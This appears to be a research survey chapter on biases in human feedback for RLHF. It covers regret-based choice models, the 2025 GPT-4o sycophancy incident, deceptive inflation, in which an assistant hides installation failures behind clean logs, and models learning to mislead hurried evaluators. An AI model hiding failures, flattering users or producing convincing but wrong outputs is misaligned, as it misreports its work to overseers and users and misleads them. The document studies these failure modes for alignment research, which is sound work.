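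Training can turn a small reward bonus into a large change in behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that training makes a model agree with false beliefs more often when agreeing responses are over-represented among those with high learned rewards. Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and the learned reward is 0.5 higher for every agreeing response. The best policy then agrees 29% of the time with a penalty of λ = 1 for moving away from the starting model, and 65% of the time with λ = 0.25. If the starting model agreed 1% of the time, the best policy at λ = 1 would agree just 1.6% of the time.

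### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that the behaviour was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

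The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The tests before release had looked good. A small number of users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live users, and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update because the results were positive. The A/B test relied on much the same kind of approval as the new reward signal. If that approval favoured agreeable answers, sycophancy would have improved the update's results in the test.

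The episode is good evidence that approval of individual answers can favour behaviour that a developer rejects on reflection, but weaker evidence about the comparisons in standard RLHF. A user who gives a thumbs-up has their own view at stake, usually sees one answer and has no annotation guidelines, whereas a paid evaluator compares two answers to somebody else's question. OpenAI had also changed several things at once, and it offered its explanation as an early assessment, without an experiment isolating the thumbs-up signal. User feedback was also among the signals OpenAI was monitoring when it discovered the problem after the release, and people can like an answer in the moment but still object to a model that always answers that way.

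### How to detect a bias

The most direct way to measure a bias is to show evaluators matched pairs of answers that differ in only one feature. If two answers have the same content and only one sounds confident, their intended returns are equal, and an unbiased evaluator should choose each half the time. The log-odds of choosing the confident one then estimate βb. Every matched pair tests the same prediction, so testers can pool the results. If evaluators truly choose the confident answer 56% of the time, about 540 comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the usual 5% significance level.

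Position on the screen is the easiest feature to isolate, because testers can show the same two answers in either order. *Cheems* found no significant position preference among its human annotators, while GPT-4o, used as a judge, tended to favour the later response. Tone is harder to isolate. When Hosking and colleagues asked models to sound more or less assertive, the number of factual errors also changed, so a tester would have to check that both versions make the same claims, or edit one by hand.

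Expert re-labelling can help when matched pairs are impractical. Experts judge a sample of the same responses with more time or knowledge, and the tester looks for features that predict where the original evaluators disagree with the experts. Hosking and colleagues used this method to find that crowdworkers trusted assertive answers too much. The experts may have biases of their own, and if they share the evaluators' taste for long answers, the comparison will not reveal it. High agreement can also mislead testers, because everyone may be responding to the same surface cue.

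A tester can also create answers of known quality. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce legal work at three intended levels of quality and asked practising lawyers to compare the results. Individual judgements matched the intended order 67% of the time, and combining them recovered most of the ranking on each task. This method measures how well evaluators track quality overall, but a tester still needs matched pairs to find out which features mislead evaluators.

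Time pressure is another possible cause of bias. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's output was correct, then checked their verdicts against known answers. After RLHF, people accepted incorrect outputs more often, with false positive rates up by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming tasks. The models had become more convincing without getting better at the tasks. To learn how much the time limit contributed, a tester could randomly assign some people to judge the same outputs with no limit. Any errors that disappeared would suggest haste, and the rest could come from a lack of knowledge, missing information or a persistent bias.

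### Biases known from psychology

Researchers chose to measure length, tone and agreement in text, but psychologists have documented many other biases in human judgement. Lindner and El-Assady argue that models of human feedback should draw on that work. The benchmark B-Pref simulates evaluators who make mistakes, skip some comparisons or give too much weight to what they saw most recently. Lindner and El-Assady welcome it as a step towards realism, but object that its simulations aren't based on research into cognitive biases or on human data.

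The recency effect shows why the form of a bias matters. Suppose an evaluator watching the table robot gives less weight to the start of a clip, and cups usually fall near the start. A reward model that scores each step without information about when it happened can't represent this weighting. The best fit may be to penalise a fallen cup less everywhere, including at the end of a clip, where the evaluator would have penalised it fully.

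Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, start from the psychological literature and propose lowering β for comparisons that an AI judge flags as possibly biased. Their examples include anchoring (relying too heavily on the first piece of information) and the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge "bank teller and feminist" more probable than "bank teller". But they simulated the biased labels, so their experiments don't measure how often real annotators make these mistakes. By default, the simulation marked the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit for another possible source of bias, annotators' working conditions, which it describes as plausible and testable.

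## When evaluators judge how well the agent did, not how much reward it earned

The standard model assumes that evaluators compare the total rewards of two clips. People may instead judge how well the agent did relative to what was possible. For example, they may prefer a robot that perfectly wipes up a small mess to one that carelessly wipes up a large one. In experiments with a simple delivery game, this model predicted people's choices better than the standard one. If people judge this way, a learner that assumes the standard model will fit something other than the intended reward, although under some conditions it still produces the right policy.

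### Regret and the advantage function

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) call the sum of rewards within a segment its partial return. They propose that evaluators choose by regret, which measures how far a segment fell short of the best available behaviour.

Suppose the table robot earns a reward of 1 for each patch it wipes. In one clip, it faces ten dirty patches, wipes eight and finishes. In another, it faces three and wipes them all. The partial returns are 8 and 3, so at β = 1 the standard model predicts that evaluators pick the first clip 99.3% of the time. The regrets are 2 and 0, so the regret model predicts that they pick it only 12% of the time.

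The general definition uses two quantities. V*(s) is the highest expected return available from state s onwards. Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The difference between them is the optimal advantage:

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

The advantage is zero for the best action in a state and negative for any worse one. The regret of a segment is minus the sum of its advantages, and evaluators follow the Boltzmann rule with regret in place of return:

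P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[regret(B) − regret(A)]))

If every action has a certain outcome and γ = 1, the advantage of a step from s to s′ is r(s, a, s′) + V*(s′) − V*(s). When we add up the steps of a segment, the values of the intermediate states cancel, which leaves

regret = V*(start) − [partial return + V*(end)]

Regret therefore depends on where a segment starts and ends as well as on the rewards in between. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is heading for the wall, but the clip stops before the crash, so the car loses no reward. In the second, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape and loses a little reward. The first clip is better by partial return, but the second is better by regret.

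When outcomes depend partly on chance, regret measures the quality of the decision regardless of the result. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high partial return, but if the ticket was a bad bet, buying it still has positive regret. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the interface presents the question.

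### Choices in a delivery game

To test the two models on people, Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed them segments from a game in which a vehicle crosses a grid to make a delivery. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, and hitting a sheep loses 50. Each move subtracts 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick, while coins add 1 and roadblocks subtract 1. Because the researchers had set these rewards, they could calculate the partial return and regret of every segment.

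The regret model predicted the participants' choices better. Knox's *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks* describes the test as ten-fold cross-validation (n = 1,812), so each model had to predict choices left out of its fit. Reward functions learned from the same human choices also tended to produce better policies when the learner assumed regret.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could be pushed towards one model or the other. The researchers showed 39 people each segment's partial return and 43 people its regret, while 42 others saw neither. Each display moved people's choices towards the corresponding model. Training people to calculate one of the two numbers also worked, with ten people in each group. When the researchers trained people on the delivery game and then asked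 about a different game with a spaceship, training in partial return still had an effect but training in regret did not, possibly because the regret training had tired the participants.

In that last experiment, the untrained group's choices fitted the regret model better than the choices of people trained in partial return fitted the partial return model. So people don't seem to add up rewards spontaneously in tasks like these, and even training only partly gets them to do so.

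These experiments favour the regret model in one respect. Participants in the 2026 study knew the rewards and could see all of a small map, so they could often work out the best route, which evaluators of a complicated robot can't do. The study also compared segments that started in the same state, so it can't show whether people adjust for an easy or difficult start, as they would have to in the example of the two tables.

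In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) see further evidence of foresight in the work of Christiano and colleagues, where the learned rewards seemed to reflect reward still to come. That evidence is weak, because Christiano and colleagues gave the same explanation for results with the synthetic oracle, which compared partial returns by design. The contractors who favoured progress in Enduro before the game rewarded it are a better example.

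### Learning the advantage and using it as a reward

Most RLHF algorithms assume partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, worked out what such an algorithm learns from evaluators who choose by regret. The partial-return and regret models both add up one number per step and apply the Boltzmann rule to the totals. That number is the reward under partial return and the optimal advantage under regret, so the algorithm learns the optimal advantage but treats it as the reward.

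Maximising the advantage still gives an optimal policy. No action has an advantage above zero, so no policy can collect a positive total. A policy collects zero only if it takes a best action at every step, which also maximises the intended reward. This holds for any discount factor, because the highest total advantage obtainable from any future state is always zero.

Marklund and Van Roy prove a stronger result, that advantages used as rewards rank all policies correctly from any given starting state. With γ = 1, a policy's expected total advantage is its expected return minus V*(start). On the table with ten dirty patches, a policy that wipes eight scores −2 and one that wipes five scores −5, each 10 below its intended return. This constant is as harmless in training as the prompt-dependent constant in language models. But a developer who used the scores to pick the best runs from different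 tables would still wrongly keep the run with three patches over the run with eight.

Subtracting V*(start) is potential shaping, with V* as the potential. Ng, Harada and Russell had identified this potential as especially helpful, because the agent can then act well using only the immediate reward. In simulations on 100 small grids, Knox and colleagues found that agents learned faster from the learned advantage than from the true reward. They suggest that this may be why RLHF works so well in practice despite a poor model of its evaluators. A developer who knew that the learned function was an advantage would not need reinforcement learning, because the policy could take the highest-scoring action in each state.

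However, the learned function depends on the environment. If the robot's bucket is to the left of the table, moving left with a dirty cloth has a higher advantage than moving right. If somebody then moves the bucket to the right, a reward model that scores states and actions may still favour moving left, although the owners' intended reward hasn't changed. Marklund and Van Roy's result therefore covers only a fixed set of transition probabilities.

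### When the substitution fails

The argument above holds only if the highest score in every state is zero, but comparisons between segments of equal length can't rule out a constant added to every step.

Suppose each step costs the robot 0.5 in intended reward. Moving its arm one step away from the crumbs has an advantage of −1, because the robot wastes that step and the step back. The step back has an advantage of 0. The round trip therefore totals −1, and the robot has no reason to make it. If the learned scores are all 0.6 too high, the same trip totals +0.2. The robot can then collect unlimited reward by moving its arm back and forth, and it will never finish the table.

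Knox and colleagues generalise this to any loop, meaning a segment that starts and ends in the same state. If some loop has a positive total, the trained policy avoids ending the task. If every loop has a negative total, it ends the task even when it would do better to continue. They compared this policy with one that takes the highest-scoring action. Over 1,080 runs, the sign of the best loop's total strongly predicted which policy did better.

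One remedy is to let segments continue after the task ends, with zero reward for every further step. Comparisons with these segments give the scores a fixed reference point. In simulations on 30 grids, this brought the highest score in each state closer to zero and greatly improved the policies trained on the scores, but some error remained. When the researchers instead shifted the scores by hand so that the maximum was exactly zero in every state, they observed no difference between the two kinds of policy on 90 grids. They don't recommend this shift, because anyone confident enough in the regret model to use it could simply take the highest-scoring action.

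### Evaluators who do not know the best policy

To judge regret, an evaluator has to recognise the best behaviour. Knox and colleagues acknowledge in their 2022 paper that this assumption is less realistic when evaluators lack expertise. Marklund and Van Roy consider it untenable in many applications, since one reason to build AI systems is to get help with decisions that people make badly.

In their example, a robot on a grid has to reach some treasure as quickly as possible. One clip shows it taking one step left, and another shows it taking two steps right, towards the treasure. An evaluator who wrongly believes the grid wraps around, so a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, may prefer the first clip. A learner that assumes the evaluator judges regret correctly, and knows the grid doesn't wrap around, can explain this choice only by inferring a large reward on the left, so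 the goal it learns includes the evaluator's mistake.

Marklund and Van Roy propose that evaluators compare bootstrapped returns. A bootstrapped return is the partial return plus V(end), where V is the evaluator's own, possibly wrong, estimate of the reward still to come. The learner fits the reward r and V together, then trains the policy on r alone. In the treasure example, V can be high at the left edge, which explains the choice without changing r.

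Their proof that this works rests on two axioms. The first is that some reward function expresses the evaluator's preferences over complete futures. The second is that the evaluator prefers one segment to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it, and that they imagine these futures using a single set of beliefs about how the future unfolds. Under these axioms, if r and some V together fit the choices, r ranks complete futures correctly.

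They tested the method on two simulated evaluators who shared a goal on a five-by-five grid but disagreed about whether the grid wrapped around. The learner recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons, a lot for 25 squares, to reduce the typical error to 0.1, with rewards ranging from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when both segments ended in the same state, because V(end) then cancels.

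The bootstrapped return doesn't account for the starting state, so its predictions sometimes differ from those of regret. The table below also includes the change in expected return, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues distinguish from regret. It equals the negative of regret when outcomes are certain, but it also reflects luck when they aren't. The last two columns assume that the task ends with the segment.

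| Score | Formula | Wiping 8 of 10 patches or 3 of 3 | Winning on a bad bet or declining it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Σr | 8 of 10 | Winning |
| Minus regret | ΣA* | 3 of 3 | Declining |
| Change in expected return | Σr + V*(end) − V*(start) | 3 of 3 | Winning |
| Bootstrapped return | Σr + V(end) | 8 of 10 | Winning |

If people do prefer the perfect wipe of the small mess, the bootstrapped return lacks a term for the starting state, which Marklund and Van Roy note would be easy to add. Their method also can't help if evaluators judge each action by where they believe it leads, even when the clip shows it leading somewhere else. The learned reward may then favor pushing against the left wall, whichever of the three models the learner assumes.

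A learner that assumes partial return can rank actions wrongly when evaluators look ahead. Suppose an action worth 0 happens to lead to a state that the evaluator values at 1, and an action worth 0.5 to a state valued at −1. The bootstrapped returns are 1 and −0.5, so at β = 1 the evaluator picks the clip with the worse action 82% of the time. Marklund and Van Roy show that if such pairs are common enough in the data, the learner will rank the worse action higher.

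The reward model in that example scores only states and actions. If both segments in each pair start in the same state, subtracting V(start) from both scores does not change the evaluator's choices, and it turns each score into the return under a shaped reward, with the evaluator's V as the potential. A reward model that also takes the next state as input can fit the choices by learning this shaped reward. If V is zero once the task has ended, the shaped reward has the same optimal policies as the intended one, even if V is badly wrong elsewhere.

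*SP3O* (2026) proposes a choice model that falls between partial return and regret and includes a version of Q. *SP3O* argues that this model may require evaluators to understand much less of the environment than regret does, and that they can learn some of what they need from the segments themselves.

### Beliefs about what the agent can do

V* also assumes that the agent will behave perfectly after the clip ends, but an evaluator may expect it to make mistakes. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) proposes a choice model that includes evaluators' beliefs about the agent's ability, and illustrates the problem with a road beside a cliff.

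Suppose the short road along the cliff is worth 10 if the car stays on it, falling off is worth -100, and a longer inland road is worth 6. A perfect driver should take the short road, but if the car falls off 5% of the time, that road is worth only 4.5 on average. An evaluator who knows the roads and values the outcomes correctly, but wrongly assumes the car drives perfectly, will prefer a clip of it turning towards the cliff. Training on that preference will teach the car to take the worse road.

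Such misjudgements are hard to avoid during training because the agent's ability changes. An evaluator who saw the robot flail in the first hour may still expect it to drop cups after it has learned not to. Telling evaluators how capable the current policy is would be an easy precaution.

### Where the choice between the models matters

Partial return and regret differ most when the rewards within a segment reflect little of the agent's progress, as in chess, where the only reward comes at the end of the game. In a race to a goal where each step earns a reward of −1, every two-step segment that doesn't finish has a partial return of −2, so the standard model predicts that evaluators split evenly between a runner heading towards the goal and one heading away from it. Two steps directly towards the goal have a regret of 0 and two steps directly away have a regret of 4, so the regret model predicts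 that evaluators choose the runner heading towards the goal 98% of the time.

The models agree if both segments start in the same state, run to the end of the task and have deterministic outcomes. V*(start) is then the same for both, and V*(end) is zero. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares complete trajectories instead of short segments for this reason. But complete trajectories make it harder to work out which steps deserve credit.

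Comparisons of single responses from language models usually meet these conditions. Both responses answer the same prompt, and training treats each complete response as one action. The regret of a response is V* for the prompt minus the value of the response. V* is the same for both responses, so it cancels when evaluators compare them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues accordingly note that most uses of RLHF in language models remove the differences between the choice models.

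What evaluators mean by a good response still matters in a longer conversation. Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a flight without giving a date. Guessing the date is worth 2 now and nothing later, while asking for it is worth 0 now and 5 on the next turn. An evaluator who judges only the current turn prefers the guess, but one who looks ahead prefers the question. Developers typically train the model to maximise the score of its next response, without adding up scores over later turns. Knox and colleagues (2024) point out that this is hard to justify if the score is a reward for one turn, but makes sense if it is an advantage, which already accounts for later turns. Under the same training algorithm, the model learns to ask for the date only if evaluators look ahead.

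The models differ again when evaluators judge part of a longer task. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people imagine how an unfinished piece of text will continue and judge it by the outcome they expect, whereas current RLHF interprets their feedback as a judgement of the piece alone. The same would apply to an evaluator comparing two ten-minute stretches of a coding agent's day-long project. Ten minutes spent reading documentation may produce nothing and still be the best use of the time.

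## When evaluators cannot see or understand everything the AI did

In an early experiment, an AI controlled a simulated robot hand whose task was to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they thought it was holding the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, argue that the learner can still infer from this approval that the evaluators value a grasp, provided it knows that they thought they saw one.

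Standard RLHF does not have that information, so it treats the approval as a response to what the hand actually did. The evaluators wanted the right thing and may have followed the Boltzmann rule exactly, but the recovery proof does not apply because it assumes that people compare what happened, not what they believe happened. Lang and colleagues analyzed what RLHF learns from such evaluators and proved that if it settles on a policy worse than the best one, the evaluators must overrate that policy more than they overrate the best one, underrate it less, or both.

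### What RLHF learns from a partial view

In Lang and colleagues' examples, simplified in the table, an AI assistant installs software and the evaluators see only the log. A full installation normally leaves a clean log, but so does a failed one if the assistant suppresses the error message. The assistant can also report a partial installation openly, or produce a long, detailed log that users find annoying.

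| Outcome | Log | Intended return | Apparent return at 90% confidence | Apparent return at 30% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full installation | Clean | 5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Hidden failure | Clean | 0 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Partial installation | Reports the partial success | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Full installation, detailed log | Long | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Confidence in the last two columns is the probability that evaluators assign to a full installation when they see a clean log. At 90%, a clean log is worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5 to them, even if it hides a failure. At β = 1, they prefer a hidden failure to an honest report of partial success 92% of the time, compared with 12% if they knew about the failure.

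In general, let b(T | A) be the probability that evaluators give to trajectory T after seeing the log of trajectory A. The apparent return of A is its expected return under those beliefs:

R_obs(A) = Σ b(T | A) R(T)

where the sum runs over all trajectories T. Lang and colleagues assume that evaluators follow the Boltzmann rule with the apparent return in place of the real one, so by the recovery proof, unlimited comparisons give a learned return of βR_obs(A) plus a constant. Training then maximises J_obs(π), the average apparent return of a policy, instead of J(π), its average intended return. Lang and colleagues point out that the same problem affects direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

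This derivation holds only if each trajectory always produces the same log. If a trajectory could produce different logs, the observed choice frequency would average over them, and the log-odds of an average are not the average of the log-odds.

Evaluators with a partial view can still be right on average. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J if the evaluators know exactly which policy produced the logs and reason perfectly about it. Suppose nine in ten of an early policy's clean logs come from full installations. Evaluators are then correct to be 90% confident that a clean log came from a full installation, and clean logs are worth 4.5 on average. But the learned return is the same for a full installation and a hidden failure, so nothing in training preserves that ratio. If hidden failures are easier to produce, the policy may come to produce only those. Evaluators who remain 90%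 confident will then still value each clean log at 4.5 when it is worth 0.

### Overestimation and underestimation

Lang and colleagues measure the evaluators' mistakes about a trajectory with two numbers, the overestimation error E⁺ and the underestimation error E⁻:

E⁺(A) = max(0, R_obs(A) − R(A))

E⁻(A) = max(0, R(A) − R_obs(A))

At 90% confidence, a hidden failure has an overestimation error of 4.5, and a full installation with a clean log has an underestimation error of 0.5. At least one of the errors is zero on every trajectory, so E⁺(A) − E⁻(A) always equals R_obs(A) − R(A). Averaging over the trajectories that a policy π produces gives

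Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

where the bars mark averages. The theorem follows from this identity. Let π* be a policy with the highest possible J and π_obs a policy with the highest possible J_obs, and suppose that neither is also best by the other standard.

1. Then J_obs(π_obs) − J_obs(π*) and J(π*) − J(π_obs) are both positive, and so is their sum.
2. Grouping the terms of that sum by policy gives [J_obs(π_obs) − J(π_obs)] − [J_obs(π*) − J(π*)] > 0.
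3. By the identity, this is the same as [Ē⁺(π_obs) − Ē⁺(π*)] + [Ē⁻(π*) − Ē⁻(π_obs)] > 0.
4. At least one of the brackets in step 3 must be positive. Either π_obs has a higher average overestimation error than π*, or it has a lower average underestimation error.

Lang and colleagues call the first result deceptive inflation. A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if its overestimation error and its J_obs are both higher. Suppose a full installation is impossible, so the assistant can only hide a failure or report a partial success. The best policy reports the partial success, which gives a return of 2 and no overestimation. At 90% confidence, RLHF trains the assistant to hide the failure. The apparent return rises from 2 to 4.5, the overestimation error rises from 0 to 4.5, and the real return falls to 0. The definition doesn't require intent, although some other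 definitions of AI deception do.

Lang and colleagues call the second result overjustification. A policy shows it if its underestimation error and its J are both lower than the reference policy's. Suppose a full installation is possible but evaluators have only 30% confidence in a clean log. The best policy installs the package and leaves a clean log. Its return is 5, but evaluators estimate it at 1.5. RLHF trains the assistant to produce the detailed log instead, which removes the underestimation error of 3.5 but lowers the user's return by 1. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting going through last week's work in detail. The adviser is better informed, but they have no time left to discuss what to do next.

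Errors of either kind can be harmless. If evaluators overrated every trajectory by 3, the learned return would change only by a constant and the best policy would stay the same. Lang and colleagues also construct a case in which the best policy looks better than it is, and another in which RLHF selects a poor policy that looks even worse than it is. An audit that finds evaluators overrating a policy therefore does not show that a better one is available.

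### Why suspicion is not enough

Evaluators' suspicion changes what RLHF trains, so making them more suspicious seems an obvious remedy. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, the assistant has installed a graphics driver, worth 1, and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for general computing on graphics cards. An open failure subtracts 5, and a hidden failure subtracts 5 plus a penalty r. When the log mentions only the driver, evaluators suspect with probability p that the assistant hid a failure, and otherwise assume that it stopped after the driver. They therefore value a hidden failure at 1 − p(5 + r) and an open failure at −4. Hiding a failure looks better to them whenever p is below 5/(5 + r), which is 50% if r is 5.

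When Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated evaluators, the trained policy switched from hiding failures to logging them openly at exactly the predicted level of suspicion. But too much suspicion can also cause problems. If CUDA is unlikely to install, the assistant should stop after installing the driver. Stopping leaves the same log as a hidden failure, though, so suspicious evaluators rate it lower, and RLHF can train the assistant to try installing CUDA anyway and log the likely failure.

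In some situations no level of suspicion works. Suppose the assistant can hide a failure, settle for a reported partial installation, or make a proper attempt. The attempt ends in a full installation with a clean log 90% of the time and in a reported partial installation otherwise, so it is worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.7, far more than the alternatives. Evaluators can't tell clean logs apart, so the learned return has a single value x for all of them and some value y for the report. If x is greater than y, hiding a failure beats the attempt because it always yields x, while the attempt sometimes yields y. If y is greater than x, settling for the partial installation is best. Whatever rule evaluators use to choose between logs, the attempt's learned return is never strictly higher than both alternatives. Lang and colleagues use a problem of this form to show that no choice rule can make standard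 RLHF work in every case.

### Correcting for known beliefs

Standard RLHF fits returns directly to the log-odds of the evaluators' choices. If the evaluators' beliefs were known, the learner could instead fit returns whose expected values under those beliefs match the log-odds.

In the installation example, let s be the return of a full installation with a clean log and h the return of a hidden failure, and fix the scale by setting the partial installation at 2. Evaluators with 90% confidence show by their choices that a clean log is worth 4.5, so the corrected learner knows that

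0.9s + 0.1h = 4.5

The intended values, s = 5 and h = 0, satisfy this equation, but so do s = 4 and h = 9. A policy trained on the second pair would hide failures on purpose. Even unlimited comparisons from these evaluators could not rule out the second pair.

Lang and colleagues show that a return function fits the evaluators' choices if and only if it equals the intended one plus a constant plus an "ambiguity" term. The ambiguity term must itself be the return of some reward function, and its expected value must be zero under the evaluators' beliefs for every possible observation. In the example, subtracting 1 from s and adding 9 to h changes the expected value by 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 9 = 0. Unlike potential shaping, which preserves the ranking of policies, this ambiguity can change which policy is best.

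The requirement that the term come from a reward function sometimes removes the ambiguity altogether. Trajectories that pass through the same states share the rewards for those states, so evaluators' choices about one trajectory constrain the values of the others. In Lang and colleagues' example with detailed logs, this determines the return up to a constant. It doesn't in the CUDA example, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages. The choices determine only an average of the values for those two cases, so they are consistent with a very high reward for success with error messages switched off.

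In small simulations of four settings, standard RLHF never found the best policy, and the corrected learner found it in three. The ambiguity was nonzero in the setting where the corrected learner failed and in one where it succeeded, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck. They also give an example in which some return functions that fit the choices lead to worse policies than standard RLHF does.

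When there is no ambiguity, the correction doesn't need perfect knowledge of the evaluators' beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a proportionately small error in the learned return. In the installation example, suppose a second group of evaluators shares the same intended reward but has only 30% confidence in a clean log. Their choices add the equation 0.3s + 0.7h = 1.5, and the only solution to both equations is s = 5 and h = 0. If the first group's confidence were really 85% and the learner assumed 90%, it would infer s ≈ 4.7 and h ≈ 0.1.

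Lang and colleagues present their correction as a proof of concept and name several obstacles to specifying evaluators' beliefs. The learner would need the probability an evaluator assigns to every trajectory given every observation, and these probabilities can differ from one person to another. Such differences help in the example above, but only because the learner knows how confident each group is. People also don't form beliefs about the complete state of a complex environment. Someone reading an installation log has an opinion about whether the package works, but not about the contents of every file on the disk.

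### Beliefs about features

Lang and colleagues suggested modelling people's expectations about the features of a situation that matter to them, and Lang and Forré developed this idea in 2025. In their model, each trajectory has true feature strengths, such as a program's security and simplicity. The evaluator gives each feature a fixed weight, and the return is the sum of the strengths multiplied by their weights. When giving feedback, the evaluator uses the same weights but applies them to the strengths they believe the trajectory has.

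This model also covers people who see everything but misunderstand it. For example, Lang and Forré note that someone may read a full mathematical proof without being able to tell whether it is correct. In their main example, an evaluator reviews computer code for vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One of the four pieces of code contains a vulnerability, which the evaluator misses. Because the evaluator never believes that a vulnerability is present, the feedback carries no information about how bad one would be, and even a return function that rewards vulnerabilities fits the feedback perfectly.

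Adding a fifth piece of code, with a vulnerability that the evaluator does notice, solves the problem. The feedback on that piece shows how much the evaluator dislikes vulnerabilities, and the learner can apply this to the one the evaluator missed. The evaluator can still miss some vulnerabilities as long as the learner knows which ones. More generally, the feedback leaves no ambiguity about the return if the true features of every possible trajectory are a weighted sum of the features that the evaluator believes are present in the observations. Lang and Forré call a belief model "complete" when there is no such ambiguity.

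The learner in this example has to recognise a vulnerability that the evaluator overlooked and know that the evaluator overlooked it. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify a person's features and beliefs exactly, so they prove a result that requires less. A richer model is enough if it is complete and "covers" the true model, meaning that it can reproduce every combination of returns and feedback that the true model allows. A covering model can be more ambiguous than the true one but never less, so a developer can't simply include every imaginable feature.

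Background knowledge can reduce the ambiguity. In one of their examples, a hand has to press a button on a two-by-two grid, and the evaluator sees the grid only from one side. A model that allows a different reward for every arrangement of hand and button is incomplete, because mirror-image arrangements look the same from that side. Adding the assumptions that mirror-image and rotated arrangements have equal rewards, and that only pressing the button can earn a reward, removes the ambiguity.

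To build a covering model in practice, Lang and Forré propose adapting foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data. The adapted model would represent both what happened and what the evaluator believes happened. They hope this will work because research with sparse autoencoders has translated language models' internal activity into concepts that people can interpret, and the translation is linear, as covering requires. They describe the proposal as preliminary and their paper as theoretical, so it offers no evidence that a foundation model can predict evaluators' mistakes well enough. Their main results also assume that the evaluator gives each observation an exact score, though an appendix extends them to comparisons under additional conditions.

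### Limited time and expertise

Lang and colleagues' theorem is about observations that evaluators never receive, so applying it to a hurried reader or an inexperienced programmer extends it. The step from the identity to the conclusion uses only the gap between apparent and real returns, so it would hold whatever caused that gap. But the earlier step, from choices to a single apparent return for each trajectory, requires evaluators to form the same estimate every time they see the same behaviour. Someone with three minutes to read a long document may read different pages on different days, and two people may misunderstand the same program in different ways.

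The theorem also doesn't cover persuasion. Lang and colleagues assume that what evaluators observe depends on the state of the environment, and they set aside the case in which an AI tells people how its work turned out. A language model that argues for its own answer is much closer to that case, so we need experiments to find out whether RLHF makes hurried people overrate such a model.

### Evaluators' error rates before and after RLHF

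The experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which people approved more wrong outputs after RLHF, covered two tasks. In one, a model read passages of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), chose between two answers to a question about each passage, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote Python programs to solve assigned problems. Groups of three to five people had determined the correct answers to the reading questions without a time limit. A program counted as correct if it passed every test in the dataset for its problem, an average of 34 tests.

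Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers in the reading task. They could consult the passage but had only three minutes per question, enough to read about a fifth of it at a typical speed. Ten computing and electronics students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases. Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions per task and paid evaluators more for correct verdicts. Evaluators didn't know which model had produced an output, and nobody saw the same question twice.

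The researchers trained the models with three rewards. For the reading task, one reward model learned from people's judgements of answers and arguments from that task, and another learned from Chatbot Arena votes. There were too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so programs earned an automatic reward for passing the two easiest tests. This imitated the students, who in a pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. The automatic reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's. Human verdicts had a correlation of only 0.49 with actual correctness.

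| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after | Change in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of the same task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | +14.3 points |

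The models' correctness barely improved, and with the first reward, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. The figures for wrong outputs are comparable because they include only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

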